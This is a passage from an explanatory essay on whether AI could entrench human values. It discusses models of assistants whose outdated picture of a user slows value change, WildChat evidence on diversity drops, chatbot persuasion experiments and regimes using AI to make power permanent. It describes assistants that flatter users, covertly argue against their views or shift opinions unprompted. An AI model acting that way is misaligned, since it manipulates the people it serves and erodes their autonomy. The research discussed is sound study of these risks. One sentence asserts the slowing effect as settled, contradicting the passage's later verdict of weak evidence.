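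The treaty could also lose its force quickly, since any country can leave with one year's notice. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend starting work now on a legal framework for property in space. Governments may find it easier to agree on shares while none of them knows who will be ahead when settlement begins. If Starship does give the United States 99% of the world's launch capacity, governments may know who will be ahead years before anyone can build a Dyson swarm.

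## Are today's AI systems already slowing changes in values?

Feedback between people and AI systems could already be at work, because it is the one proposed mechanism that doesn't need AGI. AI-run institutions need better AI than anyone has today, and nobody can build a Dyson swarm yet. Companies train chatbots on what people write and on which answers they prefer. The chatbots then influence some of their users, whose later writing and preferences help train the next chatbots. If chatbots keep repeating people's existing values back to them, those values could last longer than they otherwise would.

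*The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) calls the long-run effects of this loop "genuinely unknown". It also questions whether researchers can still find human behaviour that AI has not influenced to use as a comparison. So far, the most detailed claims come from mathematical models.

### An assistant with an outdated picture of its user

In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind imagine a society in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. Their model tracks the user's values (V), the assistant's picture of those values (M) and the environment (E), defined as the values that would serve the user best under current conditions. The environment drifts over time, for example as the population ages or the economy changes.

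Users learn from experience, which moves V towards E at a speed w, and the assistant's influence pulls V towards M at a speed α. The assistant also keeps learning about the user, which moves M towards V at a speed λ. For a single user, V changes at the rate α(M − V) + w(E − V), and M at the rate λ(V − M). The full model adds random changes of mind and the influence of friends.

Suppose Maren is deciding how much independence to give her teenage children. Her country, Norland, is becoming safer, so the best answer rises by one point on some scale at each time step. With the model's default settings, experience closes 5% of the gap between Maren's view and the best answer at each step. Without an assistant, she would end up 20 points behind, because 5% of 20 is one point, which is how far the best answer moves each step.

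If she now uses an assistant that closes 10% of the gap between its picture of her and her current view at each step, the picture settles 10 points behind her. If its influence is also 10%, it pulls her back by one point a step, so she has to learn two points from experience to advance by one. She learns that much only when she is 40 points behind, so the assistant has doubled her lag just by giving advice that suits her earlier views.

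In general, the lag is (1 + α/λ)/w steps. An assistant that updates slowly does much more harm.

| Share of the gap the assistant closes per step (λ) | How far its picture trails Maren | How far Maren trails the best answer |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | – | 20 points |
| 50% | 2 points | 24 points |
| 10% | 10 points | 40 points |
| 1% | 100 points | 220 points |

Maren might not notice her lag. In the model, people rely less on an assistant whose picture of them looks wrong, but the assistant's picture of Maren trails her by 10 points whether its influence is weak or strong. A flattering assistant could hide even that gap. If half of what she learned about the world also came through the assistant, her lag would grow from 40 points to 90.

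Once the lag has settled, though, Maren's view changes by one point a step in every row of the table, just as fast as it would without an assistant. The assistant therefore delays her change of view but does not stop it. With the default settings, it adds 20 steps to her lag, which could mean 20 weeks or 20 years, because Tomašev and colleagues do not specify how long a step lasts.

### Shocks, institutions and company values

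Tomašev and colleagues also simulated 1,000 users with values in 60 dimensions. The more influence the assistants had, the worse users' values fitted their circumstances and the longer users took to recover from a sudden change. In one simulation of an extreme shock, users whose assistants had little influence (α = 0.1) recovered quickly, while those whose assistants had more (α = 0.5) seemed stuck with outdated values.

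That simulation ended 120 steps after the shock, which may be too soon to tell whether any user was trapped. With the default learning speeds, the single-user equations imply that a strongly influenced user would still have about 37% of the gap left to close at that point, compared with 6% for a weakly influenced user. The paper's appendix proves that both gaps eventually close.

Two extensions of the model produce more lasting effects. In one, institutions follow public opinion, so when people change slowly, the circumstances they are adapting to also change more slowly. If institutions respond to opinion as quickly as people learn from experience, society without assistants moves at half the speed that outside forces alone would produce. It moves at a third of that speed with default assistants, and at a twelfth with assistants that update at 1% a step.

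The other extension adds a fixed set of values chosen by the assistant's developer. If the assistant's picture moves towards these values as strongly as it moves towards Maren's own, the equations imply that her view changes by only half a point a step. She falls further behind for as long as the developer leaves the fixed values unchanged. The same pull makes people more alike. Two groups whose circumstances called for opposite values would end up half as far apart, even if they never met.

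In the model, change in the environment is always worth following. But if Norland were moving toward persecution, an assistant that held people to their older values would help them. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also acknowledge that their population has no births or deaths, so the model covers only change within a generation. Much of the change in American opinion described earlier came from one generation replacing another. Whether AI delays that process depends on how much young people learn from AI, which the model cannot show.

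They suggest that when a user's values no longer suit the circumstances, assistants should reduce their influence and update their picture of those values faster. Reducing influence alone would not be enough, because an assistant that kept its old picture would later pull the user back towards the old values. But an assistant would need some way to tell that a person's values had become unsuitable, and that is partly a moral judgement.

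### Does the loop show up in real conversations?

*The Lock-in Hypothesis*, by Tianyi Alex Qiu and colleagues, models a single AI system that learns from all its users and advises them. The users estimate an unknown number from noisy measurements, and the AI combines their estimates and reports the result. Each user treats the report as independent evidence, although it is partly based on what that user told the AI. The AI then learns from the users' strengthened beliefs and counts the same evidence again.

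Whether this matters depends on how much the users and the AI trust each other. A trust of 1 means giving someone else's belief as much weight as one's own. The group is certain to settle on a wrong answer if the number of users, multiplied by the AI's trust in each user and by each user's trust in the AI, is above 1. With 100 users, trust just above 0.1 in both directions is enough.

Lock-in may be avoidable even for an AI with a billion users, although this condition seems to make it almost certain. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each voice less as a group grows. If the AI gave each of a billion users a billionth of the weight, the product would exceed 1 only if users trusted the AI more than themselves. Fact-checking, and AI abilities that do not come from human data, would also work against lock-in. Moral questions may also have no correct answer, in which case a group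 could not settle on a wrong one.

Qiu and colleagues then had a small language model play 100 people and the authority they consulted. On all four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations, the group converged near one end of the range of opinion. The researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority, so although the result illustrates how a loop could work, it is weak evidence about how real people respond.

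The more interesting evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT over a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted more than five million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with broad subjects branching into narrower ones. They measured diversity by picking pairs of concepts at random and finding the smallest branch that contained both. The less related two concepts are, the larger that branch tends to be. A score of 1 means that all the concepts are unrelated, and 0 means that they are identical. In a tree of a million concepts, a score of 0.5 would mean a shared branch of about 1,000 concepts.

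For concepts related to morality, politics or religion, diversity fell over the year among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. The stronger result is that the trend in diversity bent downwards on each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. One would expect this if each version had learned from users and was now repeating their ideas to them. Most other influences on conversation would not change on exactly those dates.

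Three dates are not many, though, and other measures of diversity gave mixed results for one of them. Qiu and colleagues also followed the most active 1% of users, to check whether the change just reflected different people using the site. All six measures showed lower diversity after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant. The result for the main measure narrowly missed significance, with a p-value of 0.07.

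The researchers call this early-stage evidence and say they do not know why the drops occurred. A new version might be better at some tasks, which would change what people ask it to do. WildChat also records what people discuss, which is a poor guide to what they believe, since someone could write only about abortion for a month and still change their mind about it.

### How much do chatbots change people's minds?

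AI can be very persuasive when people agree to a debate. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. In text conversations about British policy that typically lasted 14 minutes, the AI systems moved opinion by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did. Of the people who initially opposed the position they heard, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to various groups of humans. The AI's advantage over the debaters disappeared when it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did, so the advantage apparently came from supplying more information.

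Chatbots appear to change people's views much less in ordinary use. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes an experiment that randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up, another used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into a debate.

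This is the best evidence that everyday chatbot use changes opinions slowly. But values also change slowly without AI. The American opinions Downey tracked moved by about a third of a point a year on average. One point in eight weeks would be fast by comparison if the shifts kept adding up and went the same way for everyone, but nobody has shown that either would happen. The experiment also covered a single policy, and its chatbot argued against people's views, whereas the loop might work mainly by agreeing with them.

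It is also unclear how long the effects last. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36–42% of a persuasive conversation's effect remained after a month. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a study of only 53 people, found that chatbots could make people's moral judgements stricter or more lenient when told to, and that the shift grew over the next two weeks. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that using language models moved people's priorities towards personal concerns, but only temporarily.

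The direction in which AI shifts people's views matters as much for entrenchment as the size of the shift. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* tested an AI instructed either to reinforce people's political views or to weaken them. Conversations reduced people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days, with no sign that they could increase it. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), voice conversations shifted opinions even when the AI had no instructions to persuade, especially among people who initially disagreed with it. Chatbots may therefore do less to hold people to their own past views than to draw them towards the chatbot's. If so, the developer's choice of values would matter more than any outdated picture of the user.

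There is little sign of either effect outside experiments. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that AI's persuasive power in studies has not carried over to the real world. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, thinks the hard part of persuasion is getting people's attention.

### What could speed up or weaken the loop

Scale is the main reason to expect a larger effect in future. More than a billion people use AI, and a handful of companies train the leading models. If many people take advice from similar systems, their decisions will share biases. *The social consequences of AI delegation* calls this a "monoculture of advice". The systems do seem to be more alike than their users. Tomašev and colleagues cite a study which found that the preferences of 15,000 people in five countries varied substantially more than the responses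 of language models.

AI can also influence people who never consult it. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) models social networks in which AI rewrites posts or adds context to them, so that people respond to a slightly altered version of what their friends think. AI systems also increasingly learn from text that other AI systems wrote. In one extension that Tomašev and colleagues consider, this makes two strangers' assistants grow alike faster than the assistants can follow their users.

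Frequent replacement of models is a partial safeguard. The WildChat data include three versions of GPT-4 dated within eleven months, so no single version had long to slow changes in users' values. But a new model trained on data from people the old one influenced will continue the feedback loop, and the drops in diversity that Qiu and colleagues found came when new versions arrived. Replacement weakens the loop only if developers also change what they train the models to do.

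Today's AI systems have already been slowing changes in values. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude that discusses when a model should use its judgement instead of following fixed rules. Judgement should adapt better to changing norms if the training works as intended.

Competition could also preserve some variety, although perhaps not the most useful kind. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) argues that people who choose their AI systems along political lines can push those systems further apart. Each camp might then become more settled in its own views while society stayed divided.

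People also resist persuasion. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), Americans and Britons found political messages less acceptable and more threatening to their freedom when the messages aimed to persuade them. A brief lesson about AI can strengthen this resistance, according to *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026). Neither the resistance nor the lesson would help much against influence people do not notice, but Velez and colleagues found that covert influence was weak.

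### A delay or a permanent lock-in?

None of these studies measured whether people's values now change more slowly than they did before chatbots. The models show that a delay is possible, and the experiments show that AI can influence people, but there is only weak evidence that the whole loop is already slowing change.

Even a strong loop would have little protection against people who wanted to end it. Users can switch to another system or stop using AI, and developers can retrain their models. If there were a 10% chance each year that a company would thoroughly revise its models' values, there would be about an even chance of a revision within seven years. For the values to last for centuries, something else would have to stop people from revising them, such as an AI-run institution with control over all training.

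A delay could still have permanent consequences if such an institution arrived before the delay ended. If chatbots had put Norland's public opinion ten years behind by the time its AI systems took over in 2052, those systems would preserve the values that Norlanders would have held in 2042 without chatbots.

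## Could a short hold on power grow into a permanent one?

A delay can have permanent consequences if it lasts until something more durable arrives. Rulers could exploit this by using each secure period in power to prepare a longer one. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity" in the Forethought essay on path dependence. In his example, the leaders of a new world government are very likely to stay in power for 10 years. They use that time to make themselves very likely to stay for another 20, use the 20 to secure another 40, and so on. The name echoes "longevity escape velocity", the idea that medicine might one day add more than a year to life expectancy every year.

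A group might at first ensure only that it stays in power, and lock in particular laws later. MacAskill thinks that even a worldwide agreement on a few minimal norms could lead to a much fuller lock-in over time.

Finnveden and colleagues made a similar argument in 2022 and gave three reasons why a gradual start is easier. A dominant actor could secure a few decades of stability first and a few centuries later. It could meanwhile learn how to build more stable AI. It also would not have to decide at the outset what to lock in. A group that was unsure of its values could stabilise society in other ways, reflect for hundreds of years, and slowly become so confident that it would probably never change its mind, so its values would be locked in without anyone being able to say when it happened.

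Even rulers who care nothing about the distant future might take the first step towards permanent power. If AI speeds up invention and politics, a leader could face many years' worth of upheaval in one. If events ran ten times faster than in the past, a government as fragile as the average written constitution would have about a 2% chance of lasting ten years. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that leaders might therefore need far more stable institutions just to stay safe and in office for the rest of their lives. Much of the work would only need to be done once, such as reorganising a government so that it can constantly check its AI systems. After that, making the institutions even more stable might take little extra work.

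MacAskill doubts that people with a short hold on power would then give it up. Whatever people value, power helps them protect it, and giving it up can look reckless if someone much worse might take over.

### A point of no return before the technology exists

Suppose a government takes control of the world in 2035, but the technology for holding power permanently arrives only in 2105. Suppose also that the government has a 10% chance of falling in its first ten years, a 5% chance in the next 20 and a 2.5% chance in the 40 after that. Its chance of still ruling in 2105 is then 83%. A well-informed observer could therefore predict in 2035 who would probably control the permanent technology. Who rules would be largely settled before permanent rule was feasible, though the rulers could still change their values.

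MacAskill thinks it is probably already possible to reach lock-in escape velocity, because AGI is likely to arrive within years or decades. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he puts the chance of an intelligence explosion starting within ten years at more than one in three. If he is right, rulers who could secure only ten years in power today would have roughly a one in three chance of still being in power when it started.

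### Why longer terms are not enough

If a regime's first term in power lasts 10 years and each later term is twice as long as the one before, 17 terms cover about 1.3 million years. Whether the regime is likely to survive them all depends on how the risk of losing power changes from one term to the next.

| Risk of losing power in each term | Chance of surviving 17 terms | Chance of surviving forever |
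|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 17% | 0 |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on (10% divided by the term's number) | 70% | 0 |
| 10%, then half as much each time | 81% | 81% |
| 30%, then half as much each time | 51% | 51% |

If p₁ is the risk of losing power in the first term, p₂ the risk in the second and so on, the chance of surviving every term is (1−p₁)(1−p₂)(1−p₃)… When every risk is below 100%, this product stays above zero only if the sum of the risks is finite. A 10% risk repeated forever has an infinite sum, while a risk that starts at 10% and halves each term adds up to 20%. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) gives the equivalent condition for continuous time, which is that something has a chance of lasting forever if its total hazard stays bounded.

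Whether the sum is finite matters less over a million years than over eternity. The risks in the table's second row add up to infinity, but so slowly that the regime would have an even chance of lasting more than 500 terms, which is far longer than the age of the universe. For practical purposes, the sum has to stay small over the first one or two dozen terms.

When the risk starts at 10% and keeps halving, more than three-quarters of the regimes that ever fail do so in the first 30 years. A 10% starting risk is low compared with the average failure rate for written constitutions, which would give a ten-year risk of 32%, close to the table's last row.

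The falling risks are hard to achieve because each term is twice as long as the one before. A regime has to halve its annual failure rate every term to keep the risk per term at 10%, and cut it to a quarter every term to halve that risk. In that second case, the annual rate would start at about 1% and have to fall to about 0.001% by the sixth term and to one failure in 430 billion years by the seventeenth.

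### What could bring the risk down

States in the past did not become safer in this way. Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) describes a study of 324 premodern states over five millennia, which found that the risk of collapse rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. A level annual risk allowed a few states to last much longer than the rest, but it would nearly double the risk in each successive term as long as that risk was small. In some African countries, by contrast, *Cliophysics*, a 2010 analysis of how long political systems lasted, found that the risk fell at first as governments satisfied or absorbed their opponents, then rose again as those governments lost legitimacy.

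Individual dictators can sometimes entrench themselves step by step. Svolik's *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* models a dictator who tries to gain power at the expense of his allies, while they threaten a coup to stop him. The threat is credible in a contested dictatorship, but in an established one the dictator has become too strong for his allies to remove. Each successful grab for power makes the next one harder to punish, so a dictator whose position was once insecure can come to hold power for the rest of his career.

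AI could extend this process by replacing soldiers and officials who might refuse orders. A lasting lead could remove foreign rivals, and longer lives could postpone succession. Longer lives would also strengthen the motive to keep power because, as MacAskill points out, rulers who expected to live indefinitely could enjoy it for much longer.

But a government can replace its army with loyal robots only once. Suppose the initial risk of about 1% a year comes equally from rebellion, foreign rivals, succession and everything else. If the government eliminates the first three during its first term, the remaining risk is about 5% over the next 20 years, as the halving pattern requires. Without further improvements, it rises to 10% over the following 40 years and 19% over the 80 after that. To stay on the halving pattern, the government has to keep finding ways to reduce the risk from everything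 else.

Some risks could keep falling. With few extra resources, a government could make independent errors increasingly rare by adding more copies of its AI systems. Finnveden and colleagues also expect a dominant institution to learn from mistakes it notices, but this would help only with mistakes it survived.

### What could stop it from falling

Extra copies would not help against a flaw they all shared. If the yearly chance of a ruinous update were 1 in 10,000, as imagined earlier, the risk would be 0.1% over the first term, which would last ten years, and 64% over the eleventh, which would last 10,240 years. If the terms keep getting longer, any constant annual risk, however small, eventually makes a ruinous update likely within a single term.

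Splits among the rulers could also become more dangerous as their regime grew stronger. *Apparent Strength Conceals Instability in a Model for the Collapse of Historical States* (Lawson and Oak, 2014) models factions that can either accept the existing order or rebel at some loss to themselves. In the model, a little dissatisfaction is usually harmless, but it can cause sudden collapse once enough political inequality has built up. A state is least stable when its leaders are at the height of their power. Lawson and Oak lacked precise historical data and checked only how much the result depended on their assumptions, so the model suggests a risk but doesn't show that real states followed this pattern. Loyal robots might prevent such rebellions, unless the factions controlled separate groups of them. Longer lives could even make a split more likely, because an ambitious deputy could no longer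 wait for the leader to die.

Even rulers who never lost power could abandon their original values. If the chance of this were 20% in each term, the values would have only about a 2% chance of lasting through all 17 terms. For the values to last, this chance must also fall quickly from term to term. It could do so for the reflective group Finnveden and colleagues describe, but a group that had never tested its views against good objections might change its values when it encountered them.

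### Did the American founders start the process?

MacAskill suggests in the same Forethought essay that the founders of the United States may have influenced the very long run without any of this technology. They wrote liberal values into a constitution, and over about 250 years those values have gained influence and survived in a modified but recognisable form. If the United States wins the race to superintelligence and AI-run institutions then enforce liberal ideals, the founders will have steered the distant future in a direction they would have preferred.

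MacAskill says only that this is possible, and several things would have to happen first. If the United States had a 50% chance of winning and a 50% chance of then building such institutions, and those institutions had a 50% chance of following recognisably liberal ideals, the overall chance would be one in eight. The founders would also deserve less credit if liberal ideas would have been about as influential without them.

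The Constitution's long survival does not show that it has become more secure. Ord explains that a thing's age can be evidence of its strength without causing it. Suppose half of all constitutions have a constant 5% chance of failing each year and the other half a constant 0.5% chance. The average risk among the survivors falls from 2.75% at the start to about 0.9% after 50 years, because most of the fragile ones have failed. An observer might think that constitutions become more entrenched with age, although none of them has become safer.

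American history fits path dependence better than it fits lock-in escape velocity, in which rulers use each term in power to make the next one safer. The original Constitution protected the transatlantic slave trade until 1808, and an amendment abolished slavery only after a civil war that nearly split the country permanently. Part of what survived was a set of ideals that later generations turned against the founders' own practices. One could still call this lock-in escape velocity by describing the founders' values broadly enough, but a broader description also makes their survival less remarkable.

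Thomas Jefferson, one of the US founders, did not want constitutions to be permanent. He wrote to James Madison that "the earth belongs always to the living generation" and that every constitution naturally expires after 19 years. Under that rule, the US Constitution would have expired twelve times by now.

### Renewable pauses and temporary constitutions

People could also use short commitments to gain time to think. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, proposes this as a benign version of lock-in escape velocity. ("Viatopia" is MacAskill's word for a society on track for a nearly ideal future, whatever that turns out to be.) Suppose the country that leads in AI pauses development for one month as an intelligence explosion begins. By the end of the month, its leaders may see that they need another, and then several more. A one-month pause is much easier to agree to than one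 lasting decades, and the leaders could decide on each extension with newer information and better AI advice.

He imagines a constitutional convention working in a similar way. Delegates from every country would have a month to write rules for a world with AGI, such as rules on the rights of AI systems and the division of space. If they needed longer, they could adopt a constitution for one year and then renegotiate it. The process might take months, or thousands of years if people insisted on doing all the thinking themselves.

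In a comment on MacAskill's post, Jacob Watts objected that a world whose constitutions last longer each time, first a month and then a year, is sliding into lock-in. Watts also noted that a ruler who wants power has the same reason to extend each term, while people who are reflecting may change their minds about whether to continue.

Watts's first point has some force. Suppose leaders have a 10% chance of ending a pause each time they reconsider it. If they start with a month and double every extension, they reconsider it six times in about ten and a half years, and the pause has a 53% chance of lasting that long. If they reconsider it every month, the chance is less than one in 500,000. Longer extensions make a long pause more likely because they give people fewer chances to end it, which is also how a temporary arrangement becomes entrenched.

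Another commenter, OscarD, argued that people who favour rapid progress may see a one-month pause as the start of an indefinite one, and that openly describing it as extendable could make them less willing to support it. In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson had raised a related worry about MacAskill's earlier work, arguing that preventing evolution from locking in values would itself require a central power.

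Expiry dates could limit the danger. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends that major new laws and institutions lapse after a fixed period, perhaps 20 years, unless people reauthorise them. The temporary status of Intelsat's first agreements helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. A law could also expire after a set amount of computing instead of a number of years. If AI systems did most of society's thinking at 100 times human speed, a 20-year law would bind them for the equivalent of 2,000 years of human thought.

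An expiry date protects people only if they can safely let the arrangement lapse. Suppose Norland joins a world constitution that lasts one year, and failing to renew it would immediately start an arms race. Its delegates may vote to renew every year, even if most of them have come to dislike the constitution. To keep a real choice, they would need to agree in advance on a safe alternative to renewal and make sure that nobody used the year to gain control of the next vote.

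## Would competition or reflection undo a lock-in?

Even an arrangement that lasted for centuries might not determine the long-term future. Rivals with more competitive values could displace the people who run it, or those people could reflect further on their values and come to agree with everyone else. An invention, a natural disaster or an alien civilisation could also overturn it.

### Hanson's case for continuing change

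Hanson argues in Overcoming Bias that MacAskill mixes up two ways in which values could stop changing. A single immortal power could take over the world and forbid any deviation, or competition among many groups in a stable environment could gradually favour whichever values are best at surviving and spreading. MacAskill's most dramatic predictions depend on a takeover, and Hanson thinks immortality alone would not produce one. Biologists thought until recently that individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria compete constantly. Hanson also argues that immortality does not keep values stable, since firms, cities and nations can live indefinitely but their values often change a great deal.

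A firm outlives its founders only by replacing them with other people, who bring their own values. An AI-run institution could instead keep restarting an unchanged copy of its original AI judge, so the comparison with firms and nations is weaker than it looks. The values of its AI systems might still drift as they learned.

Hanson thinks only one of MacAskill's scenarios could lead to permanent control, the one in which a single AI system quickly becomes more capable than all of humanity. He doubts that this will happen, and the fact that current leads in AI are small gives him some support. Karnofsky, however, suggests that a lead of a few months could amount to several centuries of science. For a seven-month lead to equal 300 years of progress at today's pace, research would have to go about 500 times as fast, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a speed-up of roughly ten times.

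Karnofsky agrees with Hanson that competition between societies is the source of change that technology is least likely to remove. But he describes two ways competition could end without a takeover. The major powers could divide up the galaxy and commit, perhaps enforceably, never to encroach on one another. Or settled star systems could prove too hard to conquer. Both would probably come later than the first AI-run institutions, so competition would have some time to cause change.

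### What competition selects for

Values affect who wins a competition only if they change how people or AI systems compete. Suppose Norland wants to fill the galaxy with happy people and a rival wants to fill it with temples. Both first need energy, factories, weapons and AI systems, so they can follow the same strategy for centuries and pursue their different goals only once nobody can take their territory. Selection would favour skill and patience but neither goal, and each side would keep roughly the share it started with.

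AI could make it easier for groups with different goals to compete in the same way. People work harder for some causes than for others, but well-aligned AI systems could pursue any goal with equal energy. Finnveden and colleagues expect that, if people solve alignment, values will constrain AGI much less than they constrain humans.

The two strategies need not grow at exactly the same rate, because growth has limits. Energy use could double about 44 times from today's level before it equalled the Sun's total output. The table shows what happens to a group that starts equal to its rival but grows more slowly while the rival doubles 44 times. A 1% lower growth rate means, for example, 9.9% a year instead of 10%.

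| How much lower the group's growth rate is | How many times larger the rival becomes | The group's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.03 | 49% |
| 1% | 1.4 | 42% |
| 10% | 21 | 4.5% |
| 50% | 4 million | almost nothing |

A small handicap would hardly matter unless growth could continue forever, in which case it would be decisive. A 10% handicap would be serious, and Norland would have one if it spent a tenth of its potential investment on its citizens' comfort now. To keep up, it would have to postpone those comforts for decades, which few governments could persuade their citizens to accept.

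In several situations, a group could not copy its rival's strategy without giving up its own values:

- The group's values restrict its methods. If Norland refuses to lie, attack first or exploit AI workers that might have feelings, it cannot copy a rival that does all three.
- The rival values growth for its own sake. Such a rival might burn a star's worth of fuel to reach the next star slightly sooner. Norland could match its speed only by destroying resources it had hoped to use, and could not bargain with it to slow down, because the rival would not regard the fuel as wasted.
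- Some goals are easier to give to AI systems. Profit is easier to measure than wisdom, so developers might find it easier to train AI to pursue profit.
- Some ideas spread more easily than others. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that an idea might be so potent that most people who merely considered it would adopt it.

If differences like these were large, selection could displace the values that were most powerful at the start, but the outcome might still be predictable. Karnofsky describes a galaxy full of ambitious, aggressive digital beings that do little except strive for resources. It would then matter little which group was ahead in 2040, because competition would have led to much the same beings anyway.

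Preventing this outcome would also be dangerous. MacAskill describes a "lock-in paradox", in which people must lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Hanson replies that any central power strong enough to limit competition could also fix everyone's values. He guesses that values would converge much faster under such a power than under competition. If he is right, trying to stop selection could make lock-in more likely.

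Selection could be fast by historical standards. If output doubled every one to two years, 44 doublings would take 44 to 88 years. That may be quicker than waiting for genetically selected children to grow up and take power, but it is much slower than a coup followed by an AI-run institution. Selection would also largely stop once one institution dominated the world.

Ordinary saving could also spread patience, though more slowly. If two equally rich families earn 5% a year on their wealth, and one reinvests everything while the other spends half of its return, the first becomes ten times as rich as the second in about 95 years. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that altruists may save more because they care about people in the future. But selfish or misguided people can be patient too, and the most important decisions may come before the savers have become much richer than everyone else.

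### Would reflection lead everyone to the same values?

If careful thought leads to the same values from almost any starting point, it may hardly matter who gains power, as long as they think carefully. Moorhouse and MacAskill were surprised by how many readers of their drafts believed that even a global dictator would, under the right conditions, work out what is truly valuable and pursue it.

There is some evidence for this optimism. People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good. Many moral disputes are also partly about facts. Two people might disagree about legalising euthanasia, for instance, only because they expect different consequences. AI could settle many of these factual questions and point out mistakes in reasoning. It might eventually run billions of simulations for each person to show what they would think after millions of years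 of reflection.

Forethought's essay on convergence concludes that widespread agreement on the right values is unlikely. Health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so agreement about them reveals little about people's ultimate goals. With more advanced technology, people who valued only pleasure might want to create minds in constant bliss with hardly any preferences, which people who valued satisfying preferences could see as a terrible loss.

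Some of today's agreement also comes from pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 after intense pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Past moral progress may also be a poor guide because it often depended on mistreated people protesting for themselves. The roughly 200 million chickens that people slaughter each day cannot protest, and neither could AI systems designed never to complain.

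People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare them to walkers who have all gone ten metres from the same spot. The walkers are still close together, but they could be very far apart after a hundred miles.

More reflection brings people together only if something pulls them in the same direction, as a simple model shows. Suppose each year of reflection moves a person's view one point up or down at random. Two people who start with the same view will typically be about 14 points apart after 100 years and 141 points apart after 10,000. Now suppose that each year also closes 1% of the gap between a person's view and some common answer. The typical distance between the two people never grows beyond about ten points, and someone who starts 1,000 points from the answer closes 99% of the gap in under 500 years.

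Reflection might lead people toward the same values if moral realism is true, meaning that there are objective facts about value that do not depend on what anyone thinks. But the correct view could be so strange that people would refuse to act on it, or would avoid learning about it in case it changed what they wanted. If there are no such facts, the result of reflection depends on which intuitions people trust and how far they are willing to move from their present views. Two people who both decided that only pleasure mattered would still have to agree on what pleasure is and which of a vast range of possible experiences are best.

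A common intermediate view is that humans would agree with one another after reflection, but aliens and AI systems would not. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this less plausible than either broad convergence or almost none. They think that shared human preferences are too vague to settle so many detailed questions, and that anything strong enough to make all humans agree would probably influence other minds too.

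For reflection to undo a lock-in, people would also have to want to follow their conclusions. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice, not whether it is wrong. In Forethought's essay on path dependence, MacAskill writes that a dictator would not face the open debate that often drives moral progress, and could avoid hearing any opposing view.

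### Institutions that forbid reflection

Even if everyone who reflected came to the same moral view, a government could still preserve a different one by banning moral inquiry. People could also preserve a different view by modifying their minds so that arguments would not change it.

Suppose ten groups each have an equal chance of dominating the world. Eight would reflect and reach the same conclusion, while the other two would forbid reflection and preserve their separate creeds. Convergence reduces the number of possible outcomes from ten to three, but the world still has a 20% chance of ending up with a creed that only one group wanted.

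Groups that never agreed on values could still compromise. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that most people want a pleasant, familiar utopia, while a minority wants to create as much well-being as possible. If the majority took the Milky Way and the minority took all the other galaxies within reach, both could get nearly everything they wanted. Early differences in power would then matter less. But groups that had lost all their power would have nothing to bargain with, and ruthless groups could gain by threatening to create things others considered terrible.

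If AI became good at moral reasoning, it might do thousands of years' worth of reflection within months. Persuading people of its conclusions could take much longer. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare it to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC. An AI-run institution that could last for a century or two might become feasible within a few years of AGI, so reflection would not reliably come first. The institution's founders would have to choose to reflect before fixing their values. If they fixed their values first and banned further inquiry, the speed of AI reflection would make no difference.

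### New inventions before technological maturity

New technology could keep disrupting values until technological maturity, the point at which nothing important is left to invent. MacAskill expects inventions to become less frequent before then, as fewer remain to be found. He also thinks advanced AI would help rulers predict problems and avoid mistakes that might make them lose power.

Nobody knows how far away technological maturity is. Suppose it would take another 10,000 years of research at today's pace, and that every 200 years of research produces one invention as disruptive as the printing press. Rulers who locked in their values now would have to survive 50 such inventions. If each invention had a 5% chance of ending their rule, they would have about an 8% chance of surviving all 50, compared with about 60% if each had a 1% chance.

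If research went 100 times faster, all 50 inventions would arrive within a century. The rulers' overall chance of survival would be the same, unless the faster pace made each invention harder to handle. Invention could therefore undo a lock-in about as quickly as the mechanisms could establish one. Rulers who survived the first century would have little more to fear from new technology. The danger would be smaller throughout if the rulers were already far ahead of everyone else or halted research.

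### Natural disasters and aliens

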